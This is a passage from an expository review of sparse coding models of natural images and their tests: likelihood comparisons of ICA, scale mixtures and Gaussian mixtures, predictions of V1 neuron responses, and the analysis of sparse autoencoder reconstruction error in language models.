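Eichhorn and colleagues also tested directly whether the ICA coefficients are independent. They shuffled each coefficient among the patches, which preserves its distribution but destroys any dependence on the others, and then converted the shuffled codes to the random basis. If the coefficients had been independent, the shuffle would have made no difference. Instead, the random filters' outputs became almost exactly Gaussian, whereas on real patches they are sharply peaked. Sums of many independent numbers tend towards a Gaussian, so the peak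 on real patches must come from coefficients that vary together.

ICA did worse than PCA on the rate-distortion test. At the same error, ICA with atoms of equal length needed up to one bit more per coefficient than PCA with perpendicular atoms of equal length. Rounding the coefficients divides the space of patches into cells, and every patch in a cell gets the same reconstruction. Perpendicular atoms give cubic cells, while ICA's slanted atoms give slanted boxes whose corners lie further from the centre for the same volume, which increases the error. In a two-dimensional illustration with the number of bits held equal, slanting the cells raised the total squared error from 0.42 to 0.99. This result depends on measuring squared pixel error, and Eichhorn and colleagues did not think preserving pixels was the goal of the visual system. They suggested instead measuring the error in the three-dimensional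 shapes one can infer from the image.

Defenders of sparse coding can reply that ICA is not the model Olshausen and Field proposed, which had an overcomplete dictionary and allowed for reconstruction error. Eichhorn and colleagues accepted this distinction and expected that an overcomplete model with noise might fit as well as the spherical model, or better, but nobody had compared the overcomplete model's log-loss even with that of ICA.

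Zoran and Weiss (2012), in *Natural Images, Gaussian Mixtures and Dead Leaves*, later tested how well a dictionary with twice as many atoms as dimensions fitted unseen greyscale patches. It fitted slightly worse than the complete dictionary, and they noted that others had found the same. The overcomplete model's likelihood has no closed form, so they estimated it by sampling, after checking that the method gave accurate values for ICA. The reply therefore fails for modestly overcomplete dictionaries. A dictionary with a hundred times as many atoms as dimensions could behave differently, but extra atoms alone do not remove the dependence that the shuffle revealed.

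### A shared scale

The simplest form of this dependence takes two coefficients and one hidden number. Let

$$y_1=s\,u_1,\qquad y_2=s\,u_2$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the scale $s$ is 1 or 4 equally often. One can think of $s$ as the contrast of a patch, low in shadow and high in sunlight. The outputs are uncorrelated, since $\mathbb{E}[y_1y_2]=\mathbb{E}[s^2]\,\mathbb{E}[u_1]\,\mathbb{E}[u_2]=0$. Their squares are not. The averages needed are $\mathbb{E}[s^2]=(1+16)/2=8.5$ and $\mathbb{E}[s^4]=(1+256)/2=128.5$, and the fourth power of a standard Gaussian averages 3. The correlation between the squares is therefore

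$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s^4]-\mathbb{E}[s^2]^2}{3\,\mathbb{E}[s^4]-\mathbb{E}[s^2]^2}=\frac{128.5-72.25}{385.5-72.25}\approx0.18$$

When one output is large, the other is more likely to be large too, but it could have either sign. If $y_1=0$, the scale is probably 1, and the variance of $y_2$ is 4. If $y_1=4$, the scale is almost certainly 4, and the variance of $y_2$ is about 16. Schwartz and Simoncelli found this pattern in the outputs of pairs of filters applied to natural images. According to Lewicki's description of their result in *Visual Coding Part 4*, the spread of one output increases as the other moves away from zero in either direction.

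No linear transform can remove this dependence. Independent outputs would have to be uncorrelated, which leaves only rotations of $(y_1,y_2)$, apart from rescaling the axes. But the distribution of $(u_1,u_2)$ is rotationally symmetric, and so is that of $(y_1,y_2)$, so rotating $(y_1,y_2)$ leaves its distribution unchanged. ICA therefore can't find a rotation that makes the outputs more independent.

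A Gaussian scale mixture extends the example to a whole patch. It multiplies one Gaussian vector, with the covariance $C$ of the data, by one random scale. With $K$ possible scales $s_k$ of probability $\pi_k$, the density is

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,0,\,s_k^2C)$$

After whitening, this distribution is spherical, which helps explain why a model that uses only the length of a patch did so well. In Zoran and Weiss's earlier comparison, a scale mixture with 16 scales fitted better than ICA. They say that a model with independent coefficients cannot capture contrast, because contrast changes all the coefficients together.

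If the scale were known, dividing by it would leave only the independent Gaussians. Divisive normalisation estimates the scale from the other coefficients and then divides:

$$z_i=\frac{y_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j^2}}$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ set how much each neighbour counts, and the constant $\sigma_0^2$ prevents division by zero. Two coefficients give a poor estimate of $s^2$, but the average of the squares of 100 coefficients that share a scale is accurate to within about 14%, easily enough to tell 1 from 16. Eichhorn and colleagues write that physiologists observe this kind of gain control in virtually all neurons of the early visual system. They also give preliminary results from Sinz and Bethge, in which normalisation combined with oriented filters improved redundancy reduction by about 10%, while normalisation without oriented filters did only 2% worse. Most of the gain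 came from normalisation, a single nonlinear step that works with any choice of atoms.

### Learning patterns of variance

A single scale for each patch is too simple, because one half of a patch may be bright gravel and the other empty sky. Some pairs of atoms are also more dependent than others. In a talk on modelling these dependencies, Garrigues singled out edges that lie along the same line, and suggested that the visual system probably uses their dependence to extract contours.

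Hyvärinen and colleagues had already added a second layer to ICA that couples the variances of the coefficients. According to *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020), its units resemble complex cells, which respond to an oriented edge wherever it falls within a small region. But the modellers had to decide beforehand which coefficients should vary together. Karklin and Lewicki (2005), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Learning Nonlinear Statistical Regularities*, learned the groupings from the data. They kept the linear first layer, $x=Dy$, and gave each coefficient $y_i$ its own scale $\sigma_i$. Apart from a constant, the scales follow

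$$\log\sigma_i=\sum_j B_{ij}v_j$$

Each column of $B$ is a pattern of variance, and $v$ is a second sparse code. Suppose column $j$ contains $0.7$ for all atoms in the top half of the patch and $-0.7$ for those in the bottom half. Setting $v_j=1$ roughly doubles the scales at the top and halves those at the bottom, since $e^{0.7}\approx2$, and $v_j=-1$ does the reverse. If $v$ is zero, the model is ordinary ICA.

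Karklin and Lewicki fitted 400 atoms to 20-by-20-pixel patches from Olshausen and Field's ten photographs, then held the atoms fixed and learned 100 patterns of variance. One pattern separated atoms at the top of the patch from those at the bottom, and others grouped atoms by orientation or fineness of detail. As they slid a window across a photograph, the coefficients $y$ fluctuated rapidly, while the second code $v$ changed slowly, following properties such as overall contrast. The method recovered the patterns they had built into artificial data and learned only small random weights from independent noise. The patterns it learned from photographs are therefore unlikely to be artefacts of the method.

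They reported that dividing each coefficient by its inferred scale removed the dependence between the magnitudes of pairs of coefficients. This is divisive normalisation again, with a learned scale for each atom. They gave no likelihood score to compare with the figures for ICA. The model kept the dictionary equation and gave up only the independence of the coefficients.

Their next model gave up more. Karklin and Lewicki (2009), in *Emergence of complex cell properties by learning to generalize in natural scenes*, used a dictionary to describe how the pixels of a patch vary together. As *The local low-dimensionality of natural images* (2014) summarises it, the logarithm of the patch's covariance is a sparse sum of outer products:

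$$\log C=\sum_k c_k\,b_kb_k^\top$$

When every $c_k$ is zero, the patch varies equally in every direction. A positive $c_k$ stretches the distribution along $b_k$, and a negative one compresses it. For example, with two pixels and a single vector $b=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, setting $c=\log 4$ raises the variance along the diagonal to 4 and leaves it at 1 across the diagonal, so two pixels that were independent now have a correlation of 0.6. The 2005 model could change only the variances of the coefficients of fixed atoms, while this one can also change their correlations. The vectors $b_k$ now combine to describe a distribution from which the image could have come, instead of adding up to the image itself.

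### Choosing between dictionaries

A mixture of Gaussians is a much older and simpler statistical model, yet in the comparison by Zoran and Weiss it fitted at least as well as every other model, with the 2009 model of Karklin and Lewicki close to it. To generate a patch, it first picks one of $K$ components at random. It then draws a vector $z$ of independent Gaussian numbers and computes

$$x=U_k\Lambda_k^{1/2}z$$

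where $U_k$ and $\Lambda_k$ hold the principal components and variances of component $k$. Each component is therefore a complete linear dictionary of its own, with a dense code. Only the choice of component is nonlinear.

Zoran and Weiss fitted a mixture with 200 components to patches from the Berkeley Segmentation Database, which for 8-by-8 patches means about 400,000 fitted numbers. They scored all the models on about 1,000 unseen patches, so the mixture's better score was not merely due to memorising its training data. They also added noise to the test patches, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of the brightness range, and the mixture removed it best. In this comparison, models with a better likelihood generally removed noise better.

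They then varied the number of components to find the source of the improvement. A single component is an ordinary Gaussian, equivalent to PCA. Two components fitted better than ICA. These two had almost the same directions of variation and differed mainly by a constant factor in their variances, so one described low-contrast patches and the other high-contrast patches. The first eight to ten components captured contrast, and with about 16 components the mixture fitted better than the scale mixture. Further components described particular textures, and some of the rarer ones had nearly all their variation on one side of an edge.

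The one-sided components are to be expected if objects hide each other. Zoran and Weiss imagined a patch in which a straight edge separates two unrelated textures. Pixels on opposite sides are independent, so each principal component is zero on one side of the edge. In an unseen photograph, the patches that best matched such components lay mostly along the borders of objects, while those that best matched texture components tended to lie inside objects. The mixture represents a border by switching to a dictionary that already contains it, rather than by combining many atoms, but it has to store a separate dictionary for each arrangement.

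### More layers

Adding layers to a sparse coding model helps only if the layers do not collapse into one. If $x=D_1a$ and $a=D_2c$, then $x=(D_1D_2)c$, which is a single linear dictionary whose atoms are the columns of $D_1D_2$. *Efficient Visual Coding* (2013) avoids this by putting a nonlinear function between the layers. The function reshapes each first-layer output separately, because these outputs are sparse, while a linear model generates sums of many independent variables, which are close to Gaussian. Eichhorn and colleagues note that reshaping each output separately does not change the multi-information, so any reduction in dependence has to come from the layers.

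Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2018), in *From biological vision to unsupervised hierarchical sparse coding*, kept both layers linear. They trained on 400 grey photographs of 40 faces, with 8 small patterns in the first layer and 16 combinations of them in the second, and allowed each pattern to appear anywhere in the image. The first layer learned oriented edges, and the second learned atoms 23 pixels wide that responded to particular regions of a face. The reconstructions preserved eyes, noses and outlines but smoothed away hair and skin texture. Because both layers are linear, they still form one linear dictionary, whose atoms must themselves be sparse combinations of smaller ones. Boutin and colleagues reported that the reconstruction error fell, but they did not report a likelihood. Papers on models that slide their patterns across the image commonly omit it. Bowren (2021), in *A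 Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications*, observes that most of these models changed sparse coding so much that it lost its original probabilistic interpretation.

Deep generative models abandoned linear synthesis. A generator network turns a vector of Gaussian noise into an image through several nonlinear layers. Xing, Zhu and Wu (2019), in *Inducing Sparse Coding and And-Or Grammar from Generator Network*, contrast this with sparse coding, which could reconstruct images but had not led to a model that generates realistic ones. They attribute this failure to the rule for choosing which atoms are active, since switching atoms on independently hardly ever produces a plausible picture.

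Xing and colleagues trained a generator on 5,000 photographs of faces and kept only the $K$ largest activations in each layer, setting the rest to zero. The patterns in the bottom layer became eyes, noses and mouths, and those in the top layer began to combine them into faces. Without the limit of $K$, neither layer learned recognisable parts. Once one knows which units are active for a given image, every step but the last is linear, and the image is

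$$x=\tanh\Bigl(\sum_j s_jB_j\Bigr)$$

This is a weighted sum of atoms $B_j$ followed by a function that limits the brightness of each pixel. But the atoms depend on which units are active, so each pattern of active units has its own dictionary. The mixture of Gaussians had 200 dictionaries, while the number in a network of this kind grows exponentially with the number of units. Xing and colleagues offered only pictures as evidence of their model's quality, so the gain in fit is unknown.

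Many of today's image generators are diffusion models, deep networks that learn to remove noise from images and generate new ones by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They do not use a fixed set of atoms. Their likelihood scores are not comparable with those in the table above, because they describe whole images, usually without the logarithms and the separation of the mean that Eichhorn and colleagues applied. By Bowren's account, interest in hierarchical sparse coding faded with the rise of deep learning, after a convolutional network outperformed all its rivals in a 2012 image classification contest. Likelihood did not drive this change of models, since the contest scored labelling accuracy rather than fit to image statistics.

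### Finding causes

Boutin and colleagues described their model's purpose as estimating the hidden physical causes of an image, such as shapes and edges. A mediocre likelihood may not matter much for that purpose. The spherical model fits better than ICA even though it contains no edges, objects or other possible causes, so a slightly worse score does not show that a dictionary has missed the parts of a scene.

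Wrongly assuming independence can still harm the search for causes. With perpendicular atoms of length one and a penalty of $\lambda=1.5$, sparse coding sets every coefficient between $-1.5$ and $1.5$ to zero. If the same texture lies partly in shadow, where the coefficients have a standard deviation of 1, and partly in sunlight, where it is 4, about 13% of the atoms are active in the shadow and 71% in the sunlight. The sunlit part therefore appears to contain far more, although the surface is the same. A model with a shared scale would represent the difference as a change in lighting. Boutin and colleagues avoided much of this problem by evening out the local contrast of their photographs, a nonlinear step that removed the shared scale before they fitted the linear dictionary.

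## Testing predictions of neurons in the visual cortex

Sparse coding of photographs yields atoms that look like the receptive fields of simple cells. Testing the stronger claim that V1 cells signal the coefficients of such atoms requires recordings from animals. An experimenter shows an animal many images, fits a model to a cell's responses to most of them, and checks how well the model predicts the responses to the rest. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) argues that the ultimate test of our knowledge of the visual system is whether we can predict responses to arbitrary images, including natural scenes.

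### Explainable variance

A cortical cell rarely fires the same number of spikes twice, even when the image is the same. Write its response to image $i$ on trial $t$ as $r_{it}=m_i+\varepsilon_{it}$, where $m_i$ is the average over endless repeats and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the experimenter shows each image $T$ times and averages, the averages vary across images with variance

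$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar r)=\mathrm{Var}(m)+\frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

A neuron's average responses vary partly because the images differ and partly because of noise. A model that receives only the image cannot predict the noise, so the explainable variance is the part due to the images. Researchers can separate the two parts by measuring how much the responses to a repeated image differ. Suppose the average responses have a variance of 10, half of it noise. A model that accounts for 2 of the 10 explains 20% of the total variance but 40% of the explainable variance.

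The correction for noise also excludes any influence on the cell that does not repeat when the image is shown again. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* (2004), a talk based on a chapter he wrote with Field, Olshausen cites a finding that ongoing activity in the surrounding population can account for 80% of a single V1 cell's response variance. To the extent that trial-to-trial variation comes from other cells, a model could explain all of the explainable variance and still miss most of what determines the cell's firing at a given moment.

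### Receptive fields and atoms

The simplest model in common use is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model:

$$\hat r=f(w\cdot x)$$

The vector $w$ is the cell's linear receptive field, with one weight for each pixel. For moving images, it has a weight for each pixel at each moment of the recent past. The function $f$ converts the weighted sum into a firing rate, for instance by setting negative values to zero and squaring the rest. Physiologists can estimate $w$ by showing random noise and averaging the images that came just before each spike. Until the 1990s, the linear receptive field alone was the standard model of early vision.

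Modeling a complex cell requires at least two filters. In the usual model, the response is $(w_1\cdot x)^2+(w_2\cdot x)^2$, where both filters have stripes of the same orientation and width, but the stripes of $w_2$ are shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Swapping light and dark reverses the sign of both weighted sums but leaves their squares unchanged, so the cell responds equally to a bright bar and a dark one. Averaging the images before each spike therefore does not recover the filters, because the bright and dark bars cancel.

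A cell's receptive field differs from its atom, even when they look alike. The receptive field describes how the cell's response depends on the image, while the atom is the pattern that the cell's coefficient adds to the reconstruction. The two are the same vector when the atoms are perpendicular with length one and there is no sparsity penalty, but they differ when atoms overlap, just as the best vector for reading "cat" differed from the atom for "cat". In an overcomplete sparse code, no fixed $w$ gives the coefficient for every image, so an LN model can fail in V1 even if the linear dictionary is right.

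### What the standard models predicted in 2005

The models did best near the eye. In one recording from a guinea pig's retina, an LN model captured 81% of the variance in a cell's response to a spot flickering in a new random sequence. But the new sequence had the same average brightness and contrast as the one used to fit the model, and a change in contrast would have required a new filter.

The lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) relays signals from the retina to V1. Researchers tested models of how LGN neurons respond to a Disney cartoon and to film from a camera mounted on a cat's head. A linear receptive field correctly predicted the timing of the responses but not their size. A model that also adjusted its sensitivity to the local brightness and contrast did better. The comparison was fair because the researchers had already fixed the extra parameters using simple gratings, so each model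 had only two parameters left to fit on the films.

Results for V1 were more mixed. In anaesthetised ferrets, researchers flashed 500 photographs and compared each simple cell's responses with the output of a purely linear receptive field. The correlation was 0.73 for the best-predicted cell. For complex cells in cats, the two-filter model consistently did better than a single filter, but for most cells it stayed far below the ceiling set by noise. Carandini and colleagues' best overall estimate came from monkeys watching films that imitated free viewing of a natural scene. A model that took a weighted sum of the image's energy at different orientations and scales explained about 40% of the explainable variance in V1. Preliminary work with a similar model gave about 10% in V4, an area further along the visual pathway.

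The fitted receptive fields also depended on the images used to fit them. Whether fitted to flickering gratings or natural films, they predicted responses to that kind of image better than responses to the other. If a cell computed one fixed weighted sum, the choice of images should have mattered much less.

The contributors to the review disagreed about how serious these failures were. Tolhurst, who wrote the part on simple cells, thought that adding steps after a linear sum could account for many of the nonlinearities, and he saw little evidence that they changed which patterns drive a cell. Olshausen pointed out that in the LGN, the linear model predicted nearly every burst of firing and its errors were mostly in the size of the bursts, while in V1, models missed some bursts entirely and predicted others that never came. He took this as a sign of interactions across the network, which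 would mean that predicting one cell's response requires knowing the activity of others.

### The other 85%

Olshausen and Field estimated that as much as 85% of V1's function was still unexplained. To estimate the explained portion, they multiplied the share of cells that experiments had adequately sampled by the share of response variance that models explained in those cells.

For the first fraction, they listed three ways in which a researcher hunting for cells with an electrode overlooks some of them:

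| Reason for missing a cell | Share of V1 missed |
|---|---|
| Its electrical spikes are too small | 5–10% |
| It does not respond visibly to the test images | 5–10% |
| It fires too rarely | 50–60% |

Allowing for overlap, they considered 40% a generous estimate of the share of the population that experiments had adequately sampled. Models explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the sampled cells. Since $0.4\times0.35=0.14$, about 85% remained unexplained.

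The largest entry in the table depends on an assumption about firing rates. Olshausen took them to follow an exponential distribution. If the mean rate is $\mu$ and researchers overlook every cell that fires below a threshold $\theta$, then

$$\text{share missed}=1-e^{-\theta/\mu},\qquad \text{mean rate of recorded cells}=\theta+\mu$$

Calculations from the brain's energy supply suggest that the mean firing rate in primate cortex is low, around one spike per second. At that mean, researchers who recorded only cells firing above one spike per second would miss 63% of cells, and the cells they recorded would average two spikes per second. If the mean were four spikes per second, the same threshold would miss only 22%.

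The 85% estimate also counts every unsampled cell as completely unexplained. If those cells behaved like the sampled ones, the standard models would leave 60 to 70% of V1 unexplained. A later Allen Institute survey of mice suggests that the unsampled cells may behave differently. Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds* reports that fewer than 10% of 60,000 neurons followed the textbook model. About two-thirds of the others responded reliably to something, but in more specialised ways than the model allows, and the remaining third did not respond reliably to any of the images. Mouse and monkey vision differ, so these percentages do not carry over directly, but they make it harder to assume that the unsampled cells behave like the sampled ones.

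Biased sampling was one of five problems that Olshausen and Field identified. The second was the choice of stimuli. Bars and gratings can fully characterise a linear system, but a nonlinear system's response to bars may not predict its response to a forest. The third was that journals prefer tidy stories, which rewards researchers for showing where a theory works. Even the division into simple and complex cells may be partly an artefact of how researchers measured them. The fourth was context, since signals from outside the LGN account for an estimated 60 to 80% of the response variance of cells in V1's input layer. The fifth was that models predicted responses to natural scenes poorly.

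Sparse coding predicts that each cell should respond to few natural scenes. Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009), in *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, found only partial support for this. Of 89 cells, 12 responded to fewer than 5% of the photographs, but half responded to more than 25%. The ferrets were under anaesthesia, and if the electrodes were more likely to pick up active cells, the sample would look less sparse than V1 as a whole.

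### Competition between atoms

In *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, a later version of his talk, Olshausen gave the vast overcompleteness of V1 as one reason to doubt the standard model. In an overcomplete sparse code, competition between overlapping atoms could produce some of the network effects that a model with a separate filter for each cell leaves out.

Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, tested this idea with a simulated network. Each atom $d_i$ has a unit with an internal state $u_i$, similar to a cell's voltage, and an output $a_i$, which stands for its firing rate. For atoms of length one, the unit follows

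$$\tau\frac{du_i}{dt}=d_i\cdot x-u_i-\sum_{j\ne i}(d_i\cdot d_j)\,a_j,\qquad a_i=\max(0,\;u_i-\lambda)$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of the unit. The term $d_i\cdot x$ is an ordinary filter response, and the sum subtracts input from other active units in proportion to the overlap of their atoms. When the network settles, the outputs minimise the sparse coding objective.

A network with two pixels shows the effect. A short bar lights only the first pixel, $x=(1,0)$, and a long bar lights both, $x=(1,1)$. One unit has the short atom $(1,0)$, another has the long atom $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the threshold is $\lambda=0.2$. When the short bar appears, the short unit settles at an output of 0.8 and the long unit stays silent. When the long bar appears, the short unit's filter response is still 1, but the long unit's output is now $1.41-0.2=1.21$. Since the atoms overlap by 0.71, the long unit subtracts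 $0.71\times1.21=0.86$ from the short unit's response. The remaining 0.14 is below the threshold, so the short unit falls silent.

Mapping the short unit with single spots would give the receptive field $(1,0)$, because a spot on the second pixel produces no response. An LN model built from this map predicts the same response to both bars. Physiologists use the term end-stopping for real cells whose response falls when a bar extends beyond their receptive field.

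Zhu and Rozell learned a fourfold overcomplete dictionary from natural scenes, picked 72 units whose atoms lay well within the image patch, and repeated published experiments on them with one set of parameters. The units showed end-stopping and several other contextual effects. The surrounding pattern suppressed them most when it had the same orientation as the central pattern, and adding a second grating at right angles weakened their response to the first. The effects matched the published results in direction but often not in size.

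| Effect | Recorded cells | Simulated units |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred pattern size at low contrast, relative to high contrast | 2.3 | 1.16 |
| Strongest response with a surround, relative to none, at high contrast | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| The same at low contrast | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| Response left after adding a grating at right angles, first grating at low contrast | 11% | 59% |
| The same with the first grating at high contrast | 71% | 95% |

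Zhu and Rozell call the discrepancy in the last two rows small and suggest that it may arise because real cells saturate at high contrast and their model's units do not. But the difference between a unit that keeps 59% of its response and a cell that keeps 11% is large, because the cell has nearly stopped firing.

The match also depends on solving the sparse coding problem imperfectly. When Zhu and Rozell used a standard algorithm, or let the network run for longer, far more units showed strong suppression than in real populations. The sparse coding objective was enough to produce the effects, but the variety among units came from the network's slow dynamics. A model based on predictive coding reproduces most of the effects, and divisive normalisation produces some of them, so the effects alone do not show that the visual cortex uses sparse coding.

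The original experiments mostly used artificial patterns such as gratings. *A sparse coding model of V1 produces surround suppression effects* extends the approach to natural scenes. Zhu and Rozell compared their units with published examples and population statistics. They did not fit the units to particular cells or predict how those cells would respond to new images. Their work shows that a linear dictionary can produce the kind of nonlinear responses seen in the visual cortex, but they did not report a share of explainable variance that could be compared with the 40%.

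### Deep networks

Deep networks took a different route to better predictions. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to another layer that does the same. To predict a cell, one adds a final weighted sum:

$$\hat r=f\Bigl(\sum_k v_k\,\phi_k(x)\Bigr)$$

Here $\phi_k(x)$ are the outputs of the network's last layer and $v_k$ are the weights for this cell. If each $\phi_k$ were one pixel, this would be the LN model. The deep model also uses a linear sum, but over features that are nonlinear functions of the image.

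Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, compared two ways of obtaining these features. They either trained the whole network on recordings from many V1 cells, or took features from a network already trained to recognise objects and fitted only the connection to the cells. They recorded from awake macaques using probes that sample several layers of cortex, according to *Data for Cadena et al. 2019 Plos Computational Biology* (2019). The files in *Data for the PlosCB 2019 paper Deep convolutional models improve predictions* contain 166 neurons and 7,250 images, with space for four responses to each image. Deep models improved the predictions, according to the paper's title.

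A deep network's better predictions show that the simpler models left out something predictable about V1 responses. They do not show that V1 has as many stages as the network, because a flexible network can approximate many nonlinear functions, including, in principle, the competition between atoms that Zhu and Rozell simulated. A defender of sparse coding could accept that the simpler models were incomplete, but would still need to show that sparse inference supplies the missing part.

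### Starting from a sparse coding dictionary

A dictionary can also be one part of a deeper model. In *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, Wu, Rockwell and colleagues used a dictionary of small patterns learned from natural scenes as the first layer of a convolutional network and kept it fixed while fitting the rest. They tested the network on recordings from two awake macaques, with 781 suitable neurons in one and 632 in the other. The first monkey saw 9,500 black-and-white patterns, such as bars, corners, curves and crosses, and the second saw half of them.

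They compared this network, which had 24 fixed filters, with one that learned nine filters from the recordings. They also tested a network with fixed Gabor filters, the striped patches that have long been the standard description of V1 receptive fields. These are the results for the first monkey:

| First layer | Correlation with responses | Drop with half the data | Drop with a quarter | Drop with an eighth |
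|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from sparse coding | 0.453 | 3.3% | 17.9% | 33.1% |
| Fixed, Gabor | 0.377 | 4.7% | 18.8% | 28.9% |
| Learned from recordings | 0.448 | 8.1% | 25.2% | 38.6% |

With all the data, the network with sparse coding filters did not differ significantly in accuracy from the one that learned its own filters. With half the data, its correlation fell to about 0.44, compared with about 0.41 for the network that learned its own. Much of the smaller drop comes from having fewer parameters to fit, since the network with Gabor filters also lost less than the one that learned its own. The shapes of the sparse coding filters matter more for accuracy, where they clearly beat the Gabor filters.

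The advantage of sparse coding filters over Gabor filters was largest for neurons that preferred complex patterns. For these cells in the first monkey, the correlation was 0.408 with sparse coding filters and 0.319 with Gabor filters. For cells that responded well to simple bars or edges, it was 0.424 and 0.389. But most of the test images were complex patterns, which may have favoured filters shaped like curves and corners. A test on photographs could give a smaller difference.

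The network also does not perform sparse coding when it predicts a response. Its fixed filters are the ones Wu and colleagues trained to compute coefficients in a single step, and the network applies each filter separately, without competition between them. Its success supports the idea that patterns learned from natural scenes are useful building blocks for V1 responses, but does not show whether the cells signal the coefficients of a sparse code.

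### Recovering legibility

A picture of an LN model's receptive field shows where the cell prefers light and where it prefers dark. More flexible models lose this advantage. Carandini and colleagues warned that such a model may spread a receptive field over too many coefficients to interpret directly. In the networks that Wu and colleagues later trained from scratch, the first-layer filters looked like noise, even when the predictions were good.

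This happened even with simulated cells whose true filters they knew. The trained network predicted the cells' responses almost perfectly, and an image reconstructed from the whole network resembled the true filter, but the network's individual filters did not. Looking at a model's individual parts can therefore be misleading even when the whole model captures the cell well.

One remedy is to study the whole model's behaviour by finding the images to which it predicts the strongest response. Another is to restrict the model's parts to patterns that people can recognise. Wu and colleagues tested a strict version of this by describing each cell with up to ten patterns, chosen one at a time from a dictionary of 512. This predicted responses almost as well as learning arbitrary patterns one at a time, with average correlations of 0.364 and 0.369 respectively. Both were well short of the 0.448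 that the convolutional network reached with learned filters. The fixed-filter network did not have this drop in accuracy, and they ranked its filters by deleting all but one after training and measuring how well the remaining filter predicted the cell's responses.

Bowren, Sanchez-Giraldo and Schwartz (2021), in *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model*, built a model of V2, the area after V1, with sparse coding as its last stage. To find the pattern of edges that a V2 unit represents, they set that unit to 1 and all the others to 0, then worked backwards. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the units came to represent curves and corners. The model classified images less accurately than a version that used ICA, but with enough sparsity it came closer to V2's measured sensitivity to texture and could fill in deleted parts of an image. The researchers did not try to predict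 the responses of individual neurons, and noted that there is no agreement on which model best explains V2.

A cell does not necessarily use the parts we can recognise. Wu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of 24 filters from 35 suitable ones. The networks built from these sets had an average correlation of 0.445, with a standard deviation of only 0.008 between sets. Since different sets of filters predicted almost equally well, we cannot tell from a high score which filters correspond to the cell's real inputs.

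## Testing the reconstruction of network activations

Physiologists have to estimate how much of a cell's response is noise before they can score a model of the cell. Researchers who study artificial networks can skip this step, because a network computes the same activation every time it processes the same text. If an SAE misses part of an activation, its dictionary or its encoder caused the error, and researchers can examine the missing part directly.

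### Predictable and unpredictable error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked how much of an SAE's reconstruction error is a linear function of the activation. They used SAEs that other researchers had trained on three language models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a matrix $B$ on 150,000 activations so that $Bx$ was as close as possible to the error $e=x-\hat x$, where $x$ is the activation and $\hat x$ is its reconstruction. They then tested $B$ on 97,000 other activations. Depending on the SAE, $Bx$ explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, which they summarise as about half.

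The earlier example of a sentence with a topic $s$ and a negation $t$ shows how an error can be this predictable. The dictionary had an atom only for $s$, so its error was $(0,t)$, and a matrix that copies the second coordinate predicts that error perfectly. More generally, if a dictionary lacks an atom for some feature, the feature's contribution stays in the error. A linear map can extract that contribution as long as the feature's direction overlaps little with the others. The predictable share of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew, as one would expect if larger dictionaries had atoms for more of the features.

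In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) instead filled in missing features by restricting the SAEs to one subject. They trained SAEs on the Gemma 2 models using only medical text, about 195,000 exam questions and similar items. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones, and less of their error was linearly predictable. A fixed number of atoms covers a narrow subject more completely, so the fraction of variance unexplained depends on the texts as well as the network.

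Engels and colleagues measured the unpredictable part of the error by adding $Bx$ to the SAE's reconstruction and calculating what the sum still missed. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, this remainder stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries widened, provided the number of active atoms stayed the same. In other layers it fell somewhat. A constant remainder suggests that activations may contain something no linear dictionary can represent, however many atoms it has.

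But an SAE can also create such a remainder itself. Suppose the activation is $x=\sum_i f_i d_i+n$, where $n$ is whatever does not fit a sparse sum, and the SAE has learned approximate versions $\hat d_i$ of the first $m$ atoms, with coefficients $a_i$. Its error is

$$e=n+\sum_{i\le m}\bigl(f_id_i-a_i\hat d_i\bigr)+\sum_{i>m}f_id_i$$

The last sum contains the missing features. The middle sum contains the SAE's errors on the features it has learned. These errors depend nonlinearly on $x$ because the encoder is nonlinear, and they can be large even when $n$ is zero.

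A single feature is enough to show this. The SAEs for the Gemma models set a coefficient to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leave it unchanged. Let the feature's value $f$ be spread evenly between 0 and 1, let the threshold be 0.5, and let the atom be exactly right. The error along the atom equals $f$ when $f$ is below 0.5, and zero otherwise. The best linear prediction of this error from $f$ explains

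$$R^2=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e,f)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(e)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}=\frac{(-1/48)^2}{(5/192)(1/12)}=\frac15$$

of its variance. The other 80% counts as unpredictable, although the network stores the feature in a perfectly linear way.

To find out which explanation fits better, Engels and colleagues ran an SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of atoms by construction, through the SAE again as if they were new activations. They added noise to the input to imitate $n$, and noise to the output to imitate the SAE's mistakes. The size of the unpredictable error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise but at only 0.14 with the input noise. This suggests that the unpredictable part is mostly the SAE's mistakes. However, the method did not work on sums of random vectors, so the conclusion depends on how closely the simulated activations resemble real ones.

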